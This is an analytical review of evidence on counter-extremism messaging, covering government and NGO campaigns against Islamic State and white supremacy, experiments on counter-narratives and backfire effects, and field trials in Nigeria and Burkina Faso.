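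Posting more did not obviously help. The U.S. State Department (2015) recorded in a May 2015 performance evaluation that the team's busiest Twitter account posted 94 tweets a day. It had nearly twice the impressions of any of the team's other accounts but among the fewest interactions. "Think Again Turn Away" had 21,726 followers and had gained three over the period measured. A language model would have made it easier to post 94 tweets a day, or far more, but the account's problem was that so few people responded to them.

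The first measure of success on the April slides was again the enemy's reaction. The team counted complaints and threats from extremists, along with parodies of its work. This fits the department's mission in slides from December 2015, to "contest the space, redirect conversations and unsettle the adversary". One complaint points to a practical result. An Islamic State member told others to block one of the team's accounts because it had got their accounts closed. If he was right, the team was achieving something through takedowns, whether or not its arguments persuaded anyone.

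The slides also describe about ten readers who thanked the team or conceded a point between 2009 and 2015. In 2011, a commenter on an Urdu forum gave up the rumour that the American soldiers who killed Osama bin Laden had been deliberately killed in a helicopter crash. He added that, in any case, a few more infidels had ended up in hell. The team called this a "more realistic positive impact". The example is candid, because the correction removed a false belief but left the man's hatred of the United States unchanged. However, the team chose these cases itself from tens of thousands of posts.

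Khatib, Dutton and Thelwall (2012), in *Public Diplomacy 2.0*, studied Arabic online discussions of President Obama's speech in Cairo on 4 June 2009, which the US Digital Outreach Team had joined. They coded the themes, stance, tone and style of argument in posts by the team and by other users. Dan Whalen, a law student who summarised an early version for an Osgoode Hall Law School blog, reported that the team mostly argued logically and presented the United States in a good light, while other users attacked the speech and American policy in emotional terms. The team's posts seemed to draw more negativity towards the United States.

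The researchers suggested several reasons. The team went to forums where anti-American feeling was strong, and users with milder views may have kept quiet because they thought they were in the minority. Others may have hardened their position simply because an American official was contradicting them. The team also sometimes relied too heavily on technicalities. The researchers proposed these explanations after the fact, based on discussions of a single speech, and people who reply to a post may differ from those who only read it.

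The team therefore took hostile replies as evidence that its work mattered, while the researchers took them as evidence that it might be doing harm. Both could be right about the people who wrote the replies. But the team most hoped to influence readers who wrote nothing, and counting likes or analysing replies doesn't show how those readers were affected.

### Three campaigns and an advertising budget

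The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank that also runs campaigns, tried to build a better measure. *The Impact of Counter-Narratives* (Silverman, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) describes three campaigns that ISD ran in October 2015 with Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company, and with help from Facebook and Twitter. In ExitUSA's videos, former white supremacists urged others to leave the movement. Average Mohamed used cartoons to make young Somali Americans think critically about extremist ideas. Harakat-ut-Taleem warned young Pakistanis against the Taliban. ISD invented Harakat-ut-Taleem to protect the Pakistani company that made the films.

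Together the campaigns had over 1.6 million impressions, 378,694 video views, 20,694 engagements and 484 comments. About one impression in 80 led to an engagement, and about one in 3,300 to a comment.

| | ExitUSA | Average Mohamed | Harakat-ut-Taleem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users reached | 212,051 | 456,113 | 88,351 |
| Cost per 1,000 Facebook users reached | £3.96 | £2.04 | £9.24 |
| Engagements on all platforms | 4,421 | 10,810 | 5,463 |
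| Comments | 139 | 305 | 40 |
| Supportive comments | 32% | 66% | about half |

Silverman and colleagues had predicted that a little money and guidance could "dramatically improve" awareness, engagement and impact, and thought the results supported this in "a highly compelling way". The prediction about awareness is close to true by definition, because when an advertiser pays Facebook to show a video, more people see it. Some of the growth also looks large only because the starting point was tiny, as when Average Mohamed's Facebook page went from 126 likes to 859.

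Which campaign did best depends on the measure. Average Mohamed did best on reach, cost and comments, but viewers watched more of ExitUSA's videos. Facebook viewers watched Average Mohamed's "A Muslim in the West" for longer than the campaign's other videos, yet it drew the fewest engagements. Watching to the end and clicking "like" therefore measure different things, and a campaigner who reports only the most flattering measure can make almost any video look like the best one.

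The researchers knew that these counts could not show whether anyone had changed their mind, so they also read the conversations. At least eleven people who argued with ExitUSA seemed sympathetic to white supremacy. This is useful evidence that the advertisements reached the people they were meant for, which many campaigns could not show. Silverman and colleagues also suggested that even an angry exchange might create doubts that grow later. That is possible, but the Digital Outreach Team's critics had seen angry exchanges and suspected the opposite, and ISD had no later contact with the users to find out which view was right.

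ExitUSA also received eight direct messages from people who were trying to leave extremism behind and wanted information or support. Sending such a message is at least an action, which goes further than anything in the Digital Outreach Team's slides. ExitUSA's advertising on the three platforms cost about £2,160, or £270 for each person who wrote, which is cheap if even one of them got out. Nobody can be sure that the videos prompted the messages, since one writer had already left the movement some months earlier and others might have found the group without an advertisement. A comparison city or month without the campaign would have given some idea of how many people write anyway.

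ExitUSA's staff were former extremists who replied within a day on average, and the eight messages led to conversations with them. Harakat-ut-Taleem rarely replied, partly because ISD had no native Urdu speaker available. One user accused its anonymous makers of being Indian agents out to destroy Pakistan. Silverman and colleagues thought revealing their own role might have made such suspicion worse. The Home Office hid its part in British campaigns for the same reason.

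ISD also recommended steering people towards good videos that already existed, since making new ones was slow. Jigsaw and its partners did this with the Redirect Method. When somebody searches for extremist material, an advertisement beside the results links to a playlist of videos that undercut extremist claims. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein evaluated an American version for RAND, a research organisation, in 2018. They found that searchers clicked on the advertisements at about the normal rate for the advertising industry, but could not tell how the videos affected viewers.

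Targeting by search terms is more precise than filtering by age and location, because a search reveals an interest. But a journalist, a student and a potential recruit may all type the same words. The industry's average click rate is also an odd comparison, since it covers advertisements for ordinary products. A better test would show the advertisement to a random half of the searchers and compare what the two halves searched for afterward.

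Sending people to YouTube also risked exposing them to propaganda. Treacy and colleagues include a 2018 study by Josephine Schmitt and others, who mapped the videos that YouTube linked to ExitUSA and to a German campaign called #WhatIS. Because counter-messages and propaganda share topics and keywords, a viewer could get from one to the other within two clicks. Schmitt's team used a profile with no viewing history, and platforms have changed their recommendations since. Still, a view that a campaign counts as a success might have led the viewer to propaganda.

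### "Breaking the ISIS Brand"

Seven of the 30 reports in the review by Treacy and colleagues concern one project, "Breaking the ISIS Brand", which turned interviews with people who had left Islamic State into short videos and promoted many of them on Facebook. Anne Speckhard, who led the project, was an author of all seven. The reviewers rated each report low.

One campaign, which Speckhard's team reported in 2018, reached 1,048,133 people and produced 604,000 views and 296,389 engagements. Shares, reactions and comments made up 7,678 of those engagements, less than 3%. The rest presumably came from people clicking on the video or letting it play. Viewers watched an average of 13% of the video when it started by itself and 31% when they chose to play it.

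Another campaign that year collected almost 1.7 million views, but people clicked to play the video in only 266,857 of them, and the average viewer saw 8% of it. The campaign was aimed at Sunni Muslims, the group from which Islamic State recruits, but most of the comments came from Shia Muslims, whom Islamic State regards as enemies and who were already hostile to it. Speckhard's team concluded that the campaign had challenged extremism and channelled anger. But the comments suggest that it was poorly targeted for dissuading potential recruits.

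A later European campaign reached mostly men aged 35 to 64, who were older than the intended audience. Some commenters defended Islamic State, and some called the defector stupid or weak. Unlike the earlier praise, those comments show that at least a few supporters had seen the videos, but what the supporters thought a month later is unknown.

The project also tested its videos on small groups in person. Among American college students, 64% reported that a video had changed their feelings about Islamic State, but nobody had asked them about those feelings beforehand. The researchers gave Somali American focus groups a questionnaire before and after a video and found no significant change. None of these participants had found terrorist groups appealing to begin with, so the video had little to change. The researchers still called the video effective at protecting people against recruitment.

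Other campaigns in the review also struggled to reach people they could persuade. Extreme Dialogue, an educational film series, gained 22 Twitter followers from 29 tweets, and most of those followers worked in counter-extremism. Comments could also vary by platform. Reactions to "Say No to Terror", an Arabic campaign whose sponsors hid their identity, were mostly positive on Facebook and mostly negative on YouTube, where users made parodies of it. An evaluator who looked at only one of the two platforms would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicted.

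### The April 2026 assessment

*Preventing and Countering Violent Extremism?* (Sommers and Nasrallah, 2026), published in April by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, draws on hundreds of documents about programs outside the world's richer countries. Most of these programs were directed at Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates. The report concludes that efforts to counter these groups' messages rest on "shaky evidence" and quotes a UN human rights expert who found "no robust data" in 2020 that the approach works.

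Two of the main sources for this verdict are the Treacy review and an earlier review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues, who found 15 suitable evaluations among more than two thousand documents. Treating all three as separate findings would count some of the same studies twice. The lack of good evidence also leaves open whether the campaigns failed. Sommers and Nasrallah allow for limited success, citing work on campaigns that urge members of the Somali group al-Shabaab to leave. Evaluators of those campaigns can count the defectors who turn themselves in.

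Evidence on whether these programs work stays poor because of the pressures on the people who fund and run them. Governments want quick results after an attack, donors press for good news, and program staff fear negative findings. Evaluators then often settle for asking whether a project delivered the activities it promised. Impression counts are enough to answer that question, because an office that promised to publish videos and bought advertising can always show that it did so. The counts don't measure what happened to recruitment, and nobody involved has much reason to find out.

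Sommers and Nasrallah also question whether online campaigns reach the people most likely to be recruited. They cite UN Development Programme research in Africa, which found that people who used the internet less often were more likely to have joined violent groups voluntarily. Remoteness or poverty may explain this correlation. But if the pattern holds, a Facebook campaign could report millions of impressions in a country while missing the villages where recruiters do best. An expert Sommers had interviewed for earlier work on youth programs described the same problem with in-person outreach. The young people who came forward were the ones willing to talk, but the real target audience was the "unreachables".

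### French Response

Governments have gone back to answering critics openly. In September 2025 the French foreign ministry started French Response, an English-language X account that replies to hostile or false claims about France, often sarcastically. The ministry argues under its own name, as the Digital Outreach Team did, but its targets also include foreign states and their sympathisers.

Mockery attracts attention, but view figures don't separate the people who believed the original claim from amused French supporters and foreign journalists. This is true of both X's public view count and the more detailed figures the ministry can see for its own posts, and it was also true of the views of "Welcome to ISIS Land". An independent researcher could measure whether a reply slows a story or advertises it by matching false claims that the account answered with similar ones it left alone, and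 comparing how far each spread over the following days.

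## Experiments on counter-narratives, backfire and the messenger

An experiment provides the comparison group that reach figures lack. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a counter-narrative or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. However, participants read whatever they are given and usually answer within minutes. An experiment can show whether a message persuades people who pay attention to it, but not whether anyone would have stopped scrolling to read it.

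### The Campbell review

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) reviewed such experiments in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. They screened about 2,000 records and kept 19 studies, 12 of them randomised. In the other seven, researchers questioned the same people more than once, without a control group. Most participants were university or school students, and ten of the studies took place in North America.

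Few of these studies tested anything like a message against Islamic State. The review included any attempt to challenge a hostile story about another group, on the theory that such stories prepare people to accept violence. Israeli pupils learned about Poles who had helped Jews during the Second World War, Romanians read favourable accounts of Hungarians, and American students watched clips of Muslims helping their neighbours. Only two studies used material that their designers labelled extremist. Another study tested videos of Muslims living happily in the United States after September 2001, the theme of the State Department's "Shared Values" campaign. It had no control group, and viewers' attitudes towards Americans did not improve significantly.

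Across 11 randomised studies, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). These risk factors were attitudes such as hostility towards another group or a feeling that it posed a threat. A typical person who saw a counter-narrative scored lower on them than about 65% of the control group. In the seven studies without a control group, the average change was 0.05 and could have been due to chance.

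CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, relies on this review to rate counter-narratives "Effective" at reducing risk factors. The site gives the effect as 0.23, which is the weak end of the review's confidence interval, not its estimate. The label is a bigger problem, because an official could easily assume from it that somebody had tested the practice on people at risk of joining a violent group.

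Some techniques did better than others, although the differences between them were not statistically significant:

- Examples that contradict a stereotype, such as a kind or admirable member of the disliked group, reduced risk factors by 0.40 in six studies.
- Alternative accounts, which retell the same events from another side, reduced them by 0.39 in three studies, all from one paper about Israelis and Palestinians.
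- Inoculation, the technique behind prebunking, reduced them by 0.57, but in only one study. American students received a warning and counter-arguments before watching 40 minutes of a film that accuses the US government of a role in the September 2001 attacks.
- Persuasion through a story with a sympathetic character had no effect in the one randomised study that tried it.

A later experiment adds to the thin evidence on inoculation. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical Islamist disinformation*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, participants watched a training video about misleading techniques and then either an Islamist or an Islamophobic video that used them. Compared with a control group, they agreed with the hostile video less, thought it less reliable and were less willing to share it. The training video never mentioned Islam, so it gave viewers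 no religious or political position to resist.

Counter-narratives reduced the feeling that another group was physically dangerous by 0.60, but did not reliably reduce the feeling that it threatened the participants' values or interests. Most of that inconsistency came from one study, in which positive portrayals of Muslims appeared to increase this second kind of threat by 1.68, a very large effect. But participants in that study were asked whether "most people would think less of a Muslim". They may have concluded only that other people were prejudiced, which is a strange belief to count as a step towards extremism.

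The review's evidence is weakest on the outcome governments care about most, intent to act violently. The reviewers classed three studies under this outcome, and none showed an effect. One measured Americans' support for US military action in Muslim countries. The other two, reported in a single paper, measured Germans' agreement with statements such as the claim that the caliphate offers Muslims a solution. None measured participants' own willingness to hurt anyone. According to the headline of the review's plain-language summary, counter-narratives have no effect on intent to act violently, but the summary later describes the evidence, correctly, as inconclusive.

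Carthy is also on a team planning a review closer to what governments do. Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *PROTOCOL*, set out how they will search for evaluations of state, provincial or national campaigns against violent extremism. They will include a campaign delivered by a charity only if it openly acknowledges the government's role, which excludes secretly sponsored work such as Britain's. Their main outcome is a decline in violent behaviour, and they will also look for harm, including free publicity for extremists and lower trust in government. They cite campaigns against smoking, drugs and drink-driving as evidence that mass communication can both change behaviour and do damage. The finished review does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

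### Nine messages for 886 American Muslims

Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, tested messages against Islamic State on members of the faith from which it recruits. They found 886 American Muslims through an online survey panel and assigned each at random to one of ten groups. Nine groups read a paragraph that began by naming its speaker: the US government, an imam or an Islamic State defector. Each speaker made one of three arguments:

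- The social argument described how the fighters had wrecked schools and hospitals and killed innocent people.
- The political argument called them arrogant opportunists who lie to lonely and insecure people for power and money.
- The religious argument quoted the Quranic verse that compares taking one life to killing all of humanity.

The tenth group, the control, read a passage about the study of political systems. Everyone then rated five statements, including "I would consider joining this group", on a scale from 1 to 7.

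On average, the messages reduced support for Islamic State, which fell by 0.107 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in exposure (β = −0.107). This understates the effect because nine in ten participants saw a message, so exposure hardly varied. Average support was 3.39 in the control group and 3.03 in the whole sample, so people who saw a message must have scored roughly 0.4 points lower than those who did not.

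The content of a message mattered more than its source. The coefficients were −0.52 for political arguments, −0.37 for social ones and −0.22 for religious ones, though the religious result could have been due to chance. By source, they were −0.43 for the defector, −0.37 for the imam and −0.31 for the government. Only two of the nine individual messages clearly outperformed the control text. The political argument from a defector lowered support by 0.79 points, and the social argument from an imam lowered it by 0.49.

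The researchers expected a different result among people with a high need for closure, meaning a desire for any firm answer over ambiguity. Such people tend to seize on information that settles a question and then hold to that answer. Extremist groups offer them a division of the world into good and evil, clear rules and a definite purpose. Earlier work, including surveys of prisoners affiliated with terrorist organisations, had linked this trait to support for violence.

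They combined this idea with the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People who feel pressed in this way become angry, and may silently argue back, disparage the speaker or become more drawn to what they were told to reject. For someone with a high need for closure, the message also threatens their certainty, so a counter-narrative would be expected to push that person towards Islamic State.

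The data seemed to support this. The interaction between reading a message and need for closure was positive (β = 0.154), so the more participants valued certainty, the less well the messages worked. The researchers then compared each message with the control group and reported backfire for five of the nine messages. The table shows the p-value for each interaction, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real interaction.

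| Speaker | Social argument | Political argument | Religious argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | No clear backfire (p = 0.10) | No clear backfire (p = 0.15) | Backfire (p = 0.02) |
| Imam | Backfire (p = 0.02) | No clear backfire (p = 0.37) | Backfire (p = 0.02) |
| Defector | Backfire (p < 0.01) | No clear backfire (p = 0.25) | Backfire (p = 0.04) |

### Whether governments should stop

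Bélanger and colleagues concluded that governments and charities should not use counter-narratives, which in their view "accelerate the very phenomenon" that policy makers want to stop. Later in the paper they suggest sending messages to narrow, carefully chosen audiences, and by the end they ask only for "careful consideration". Their evidence supports the milder advice better.

The first difficulty is that the participants were unlike American Muslims in general. Half had completed a postgraduate degree and 68.5% were white. They also averaged 3.03 out of 7 on questions about liking and joining Islamic State, which is remarkably high for any group of ordinary Americans. Some may have held such views, but paid online panels also attract respondents who click through without reading. Being more educated or further to the political right predicted support for the group more strongly than reading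 any counter-narrative did. That result is hard to interpret, and it is a reason to treat the other findings with caution.

The second is how the researchers identified people at risk. They used need for closure, which they measured with two statements, one about enjoying an orderly life and the other about disliking situations that are hard to predict. Plenty of ordinary people would agree with both. The average score was 5.11 out of 7, so even the people the analysis treated as low in need for closure, one standard deviation below average, scored at about the middle of the scale. In the control group, which had read nothing about Islamic State, people with a high need for closure were no more supportive of it than anyone else, and if anything slightly less so.

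All nine comparisons also depend on the same control group of around 90 people. If that group happened to include a few too many people who liked structure and despised Islamic State, every message would seem to backfire, and all five results could come from that one chance imbalance. Running nine tests also makes a false positive more likely. Under a common correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, four of the five results would no longer be significant.

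The analysis also does not clearly separate messages that do harm from messages that stop working. The paper reports how need for closure related to support within each group, but does not directly compare high-closure people who read a message with high-closure people who did not. A rough estimate from the published averages and slopes is that high-closure participants would have scored about 3.3 after the imam's social message, against 3.1 in the control group, a gap too small to mean much with so few people. Low-closure participants would have scored about 2.5 against 3.7. The "backfire" in this case is mostly a large benefit for low-closure participants that high-closure participants did not share. For the government's religious message, the same calculation gives about 3.8 against 3.0, which does look like harm.

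Everyone who read a counter-narrative first read that the situation in Iraq and Syria was "volatile and unsettling", while the control group read about Plato and Confucius, so part of any difference between the groups could come from being reminded of a war. The survey also did not measure anger, counter-arguing or any other sign of reactance, which the theory says causes the backfire.

Finally, the participants gave their answers straight after reading one paragraph. Their attitudes might have faded within hours or, as Silverman and colleagues hoped for ExitUSA's angry commenters, softened after some thought. The radio drama in Burkina Faso was a much more serious attempt to change minds, with weekly listening sessions over 12 weeks in a trial that covered 132 villages and 2,904 people. Even so, *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention* (2022) reports only modest changes.

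None of this shows that counter-narratives are safe. The experiment remains a reasonable warning against quoting scripture to people who may be drawn to a violent religious group, whoever the speaker is. But it doesn't support abandoning the political argument, which had the best average result and didn't clearly backfire with any speaker. Bélanger and colleagues suggest that learning how the group exploits its followers may disillusion people. Former members are best placed to deliver that message.

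### Arguments that people make for themselves

If reactance is a response to pressure, a counter-narrative might work better when the audience supplies the argument. *Countering Terrorist Narratives* (Carthy and Sarma, 2023) tested this with 150 undergraduates, who read an invented text justifying violence by Hamas. Some were given a counter-narrative with rational objections to the violence, while others had to come up with their own.

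The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation?* reports that participants first solved brain-teasers with tempting wrong answers, a test of whether people stop and reflect. The arguments participants came up with themselves reduced their acceptance of terrorist violence whatever their score. The ready-made arguments had less effect, and the most reflective students who saw them regarded Hamas's violence as more legitimate than similar students who had seen no counter-narrative.

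Bélanger and colleagues found backfire in people who want a quick, firm answer. Carthy and Sarma found it in almost the opposite group, people who resist quick answers. Both findings might be true, since closed-minded people can resent contradiction and thoughtful people can resent a poor argument. But 150 students divided among several conditions leave only a few dozen in each, and only some of those are highly reflective. Since both studies are small and find backfire in different people, each may have picked up some noise.

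Carthy (2020), in *Preventing violent radicalisation*, the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, notes that the terrorist text had affected the critical thinkers less to begin with. A counter-narrative therefore had less influence to undo, so it could do little good and could more easily irritate them.

The result for self-made arguments is more useful because it did not depend on picking out a subgroup. It is hard to apply in mass campaigns, since an advertisement can't make viewers come up with a rebuttal, but a classroom, a youth worker or an interactive program could.

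Changing a message's wording is an easier way to lower resistance. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses covering 28 articles published between 2005 and 2024, compared messages whose language was more or less threatening to people's freedom to decide. The more threatening language increased anger (r = 0.21) and reactance (r = 0.20). These correlations are modest, but they come from many experiments, and changing "you must reject this" to "here is what we found" takes little effort. All nine of Bélanger's messages ended by announcing that "violence by the Islamic State (also known as ISIS) is unacceptable", which told readers what to conclude. But that ending can't by itself explain the backfire, because the political messages had it too.

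Admitting that the other side has a case may also help. *Public Mental Health Approaches to Online Radicalisation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which Josephine Schmitt and colleagues compared two stories about the German refugee debate. One gave only the counter-message, and the other also included the view it opposed. Readers of the two-sided story felt less reactance, which in turn led to a larger shift in their attitudes. But a two-sided message also repeats some of the extremists' case to people who may not have heard it.

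### Why factual corrections rarely backfire

The wider debate about backfire began with research on factual beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave American students mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, sometimes followed by a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. The result became famous, but the samples were small, and the corrections did not backfire on every topic or in every version of the experiment.

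Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). Across five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 topics, many chosen because partisans care about them, they found no correction that backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, including when the facts were embarrassing for their own side.

In a later review, *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer similarly judged that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. They attributed much of its apparent frequency to unreliable measures and weak study designs. Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that backfire does not explain why false political beliefs last. He wrote that corrections usually work, but their effects fade and people keep hearing the false claim.

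These findings and Bélanger's can both be right, because the researchers measured different things. A reader can change their mind about whether a weapon existed without giving up anything important, but whether they like Islamic State is closer to a question of loyalty. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), for example, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected false statements that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Similarly, the Urdu commenter gave up the helicopter rumour but went on hating the United States.

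The audiences also differ, because a national sample contains many loyal Republicans and Democrats but almost nobody committed to a violent movement. Experiments like Wood and Porter's show that backfire is uncommon among ordinary people with strong opinions, but they can't rule it out among a few hundred sympathisers. *When countermessaging backfires* (Bélanger, Schumpe and colleagues, 2021) instead examined obsessive passion, a consuming attachment to a cause, as a source of reactance. Obsessive passion is at least a more direct sign of commitment than a preference for an orderly life.

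Bélanger's finding may also be spurious. It relies on a crude two-item measure, a subgroup and a modest sample, all of which Swire-Thompson and her colleagues warned about. Nyhan and Reifler's result also looked convincing until larger studies failed to find the effect. Until someone repeats Bélanger's experiment on a larger and better sample, officials have good reason to expect a plain factual correction to help a little or do nothing, but less reason to be confident about messages that attack a person's faith or allegiance.

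A ministry that answers foreign disinformation by publishing water-test results is correcting a fact, and fact-checking experiments give it little reason to fear backfire. Those experiments don't offer the same reassurance if the ministry tells angry residents that their movement is a foreign puppet, because it is then attacking a group they belong to.

### Does a government label weaken the message?

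Officials and expert panels have long assumed that governments make poor messengers. Bélanger's experiment is one of the few to attribute a counter-narrative to a government and compare it with other messengers. The government came last, at −0.31, but the imam's −0.37 was only slightly better, and the researchers did not test whether the gap between the defector and the government was statistically significant. By their figures, changing the argument from religious to political made more than twice as much difference as changing the speaker from the government to a defector.

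Trusted speakers did not prevent the reported backfire either. One of the government's three messages backfired, while the imam and the defector each had two that did. This is some evidence against the common advice to find a credible religious voice, although the doubts about the closure measure apply to this comparison too.

Official sources do better in experiments on health rumours. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2017), showed people a simulated Twitter feed with a false claim about the Zika virus. A correction from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reduced false beliefs without hurting the agency's credibility, while a single correction from another user did not reduce them. Toni van der Meer and Yan Jin (2020) also found that government agencies and news media corrected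 beliefs about a disease outbreak better than social peers did.

Whether an official source weakens a correction therefore depends on what the audience thinks of that source on the subject. Jimmy Guillory and Lisa Geraci (2013) separated trustworthiness from expertise in experiments about a politician accused of taking bribes. Corrections from trustworthy people reduced reliance on the false story, whereas expertise alone made no difference. Even a government that knows more than anyone about a drone strike may fail to convince people who don't trust it on the subject.

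A speaker can also be more persuasive when he argues against his own apparent interest. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested rebuttals of the rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. A denial from a Republican politician was the most effective, since Republicans stood to benefit from the rumour. The Islamic State defector has some of the same advantage, because he is criticising a group he chose to join.

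These studies mostly involved Americans reading about American matters. A resident of Baghdad sees the State Department's seal in light of a different history with the United States, and the phrase "the United States Government has said" on a survey page only weakly reproduces that experience. Participants also had to read the text, whereas on a real platform a seal may put people off before they reach the first sentence, or may make the message news, as it did for "Welcome to ISIS Land". None of these experiments hid the sponsor and then revealed it, as happened to the audience of Help for Syria in 2016.

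## Field experiments with mass messaging and prebunking

A field experiment assigns people at random, as a survey experiment does, but delivers the message where they would normally come across it. An advertisement on X competes with everything else in the feed, and many users scroll past it or never receive it. Researchers can count what people post over the following months, instead of asking what they think a minute after reading a paragraph. But platforms decide who receives an advertisement, and one message changes little of what a person does online, so even with tens of thousands of users, researchers can struggle to tell a real effect from chance.

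### Celebrity videos in Nigeria

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 73,136 X users in Nigeria. The researchers knew more about their audience than most counter-messaging campaigns have. They used a language model trained on Nigerian social media to score 1.7 billion posts for hate, then sampled users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that scored high for hate against a Nigerian ethnic group. They checked 50 of the eligible users by hand and judged that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

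In a 42-second video, seven Nigerian actors, musicians and comedians from different ethnic groups asked viewers to stop posting hate, because it contributes to violence and makes everyone less safe. X showed the video as an advertisement for 20 weeks, from 29 November 2023 to 17 April 2024.

A change in one person's posts might also affect a friend in the control group. The researchers therefore sorted users who often mentioned each other into 4,253 clusters and randomly assigned whole clusters to treatment or control. They then switched each user's assignment with a probability of 0.18. This left some users surrounded by people in the other group, which let the researchers look for effects that spread between friends. They found none among the participants, who rarely reposted one another.

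During the campaign, users in the treatment group posted and reposted 2.5% less hateful content than the control group (p = 0.032). Before the trial, the average participant made 3.9 hateful posts and reposts a month, so a 2.5% reduction is roughly one fewer per person every ten months.

### From everyone assigned to everyone reached

The 2.5% figure is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to receive the video, including those it never reached. X delivered the advertisement to 17,650 users, or 45.8% of the treatment group. If it changed nothing for the others, the whole effect must have come from the users it reached:

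- Effect on everyone assigned = share reached × effect on those reached
- 2.5% = 0.458 × effect on those reached
- Effect on those reached = 2.5% ÷ 0.458 ≈ 5.5%

Comparing the users reached on X directly with the control group would be misleading, because heavy users are probably easier to reach. Dividing by the share reached keeps the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the control group saw the video, so the researchers withdrew an advertisement whenever a user liked or reposted it, to keep it out of other people's feeds.

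A government deciding whether to pay for such a campaign should look mainly at the 2.5%, since its own advertisements would also miss many of their targets. The 5.5% applies only to users the video reached, and X showed it to them an average of about 52 times each, or 916,278 times in total.

The campaign cost about $7,500 a month. The researchers estimated that it cost 71% less per percentage point of reduction than X's own moderation. That estimate is shaky because it relies on rough guesses about moderators' pay and effectiveness, and compares a 2.5% cut among the treated users with moderation that covers about three million Nigerians.

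### Less hate or less posting?

The treatment group's total posting also fell, by 4.6%, and its reposting fell by 5.7%. The difference between the declines in hate and in total posting could be due to chance, so the trial gives no reason to think that hate became a smaller share of what these users posted. Some may have reconsidered before posting an insult, while others may have tired of seeing the same video and spent less time on X. Either response would expose other people to less hate, but only the first would mean that the message persuaded anyone.

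The results are also weaker for the more hateful users, who matter most. Hate fell by 3.2% among the half of users who had posted the smaller share of it (p = 0.017), and by 1.9% among the more hateful half, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Even the more hateful half includes users who posted little hate, because it made up only 0.5% of the median user's posts. The gap between the halves is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, so we can't conclude from the trial that the video failed with the more hateful users. There was no sign of the backfire that Bélanger and colleagues reported among people they considered at risk.

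According to Jahani and colleagues, about 75% of the effect lasted through the four months after the campaign. They estimated this by measuring how far each user's change during the campaign carried over into the later period, not by comparing the two groups in those months. Most of those changes had nothing to do with the video, so the 75% may largely reflect stable posting habits.

The treated users' posting had also dipped slightly in the two months before the first advertisement. The researchers think some users deleted older posts after seeing the video, as users did in an earlier study of replies to hateful posts. The groups may also have started to drift apart by chance, which would matter because the main effect is so small.

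### The 53% estimate

In the study, the video may also have reduced the sharing of hateful posts by people who never received it. The researchers picked 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience in the treatment group, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9% less (p = 0.019). People outside the trial reposted them 2.1% less, though this result could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

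The researchers then multiplied the effect of one point by these accounts' actual exposure and estimated an average fall of about 53%. Eighteen points at 2.9% each would give roughly that figure. This extrapolation assumes that every extra point has the same effect, and it also magnifies the uncertainty. The confidence interval for a single point runs from 0.54% to 5.4%, so the fall over 18 points could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%.

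The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the direct effect, a 2.6% drop in treated users' own hateful reposts. If treated users made up 18% of an account's audience, that drop alone would have reduced the account's reposts by less than half a percent. The researchers suggest that X's ranking system responded to the lower engagement by showing the posts to fewer people, but they had no access to that system. When they weighted each account's audience by how hateful the shared posts were, the effect shrank to 0.86% per point and could have been due to chance.

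### A radio drama in Burkina Faso

In Burkina Faso, Rezarta Bilali tested a much longer alternative narrative. *Voices For Peace* (Bilali, 2019) evaluated the first 52 episodes of the radio drama *Wuro Potal*, about 13 hours in total. The drama is set in a fictional city with a corrupt mayor and abusive police, where an armed group recruits young people who cannot find work. It does not rebut any real group's propaganda. Two sympathetic characters, Welore and Pendo, campaign against corruption and press officials to keep their promises. The story also shows that the police are not always trustworthy and that cooperating with them can be dangerous. After one man warns the authorities of an attack, the armed group hunts for him.

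Bilali paired similar villages and randomly chose one of each pair to hear the drama before it was broadcast. Facilitators took recordings to 66 villages every week for 12 weeks and paid selected residents to attend. The participants lived in the place the drama was meant for, but they didn't have to choose it over another station. The results are therefore better evidence of how the drama can affect people who listen than of how many would tune in.

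About 18% of the people invited attended no session. Being invited lowered the score for justifying violence by 0.042 points on a four-point scale. Dividing by the 82% who attended, as in the Nigeria calculation, gives a reduction of 0.051 points among those who attended. Both effects are small, about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, partly because most villagers already rejected violence.

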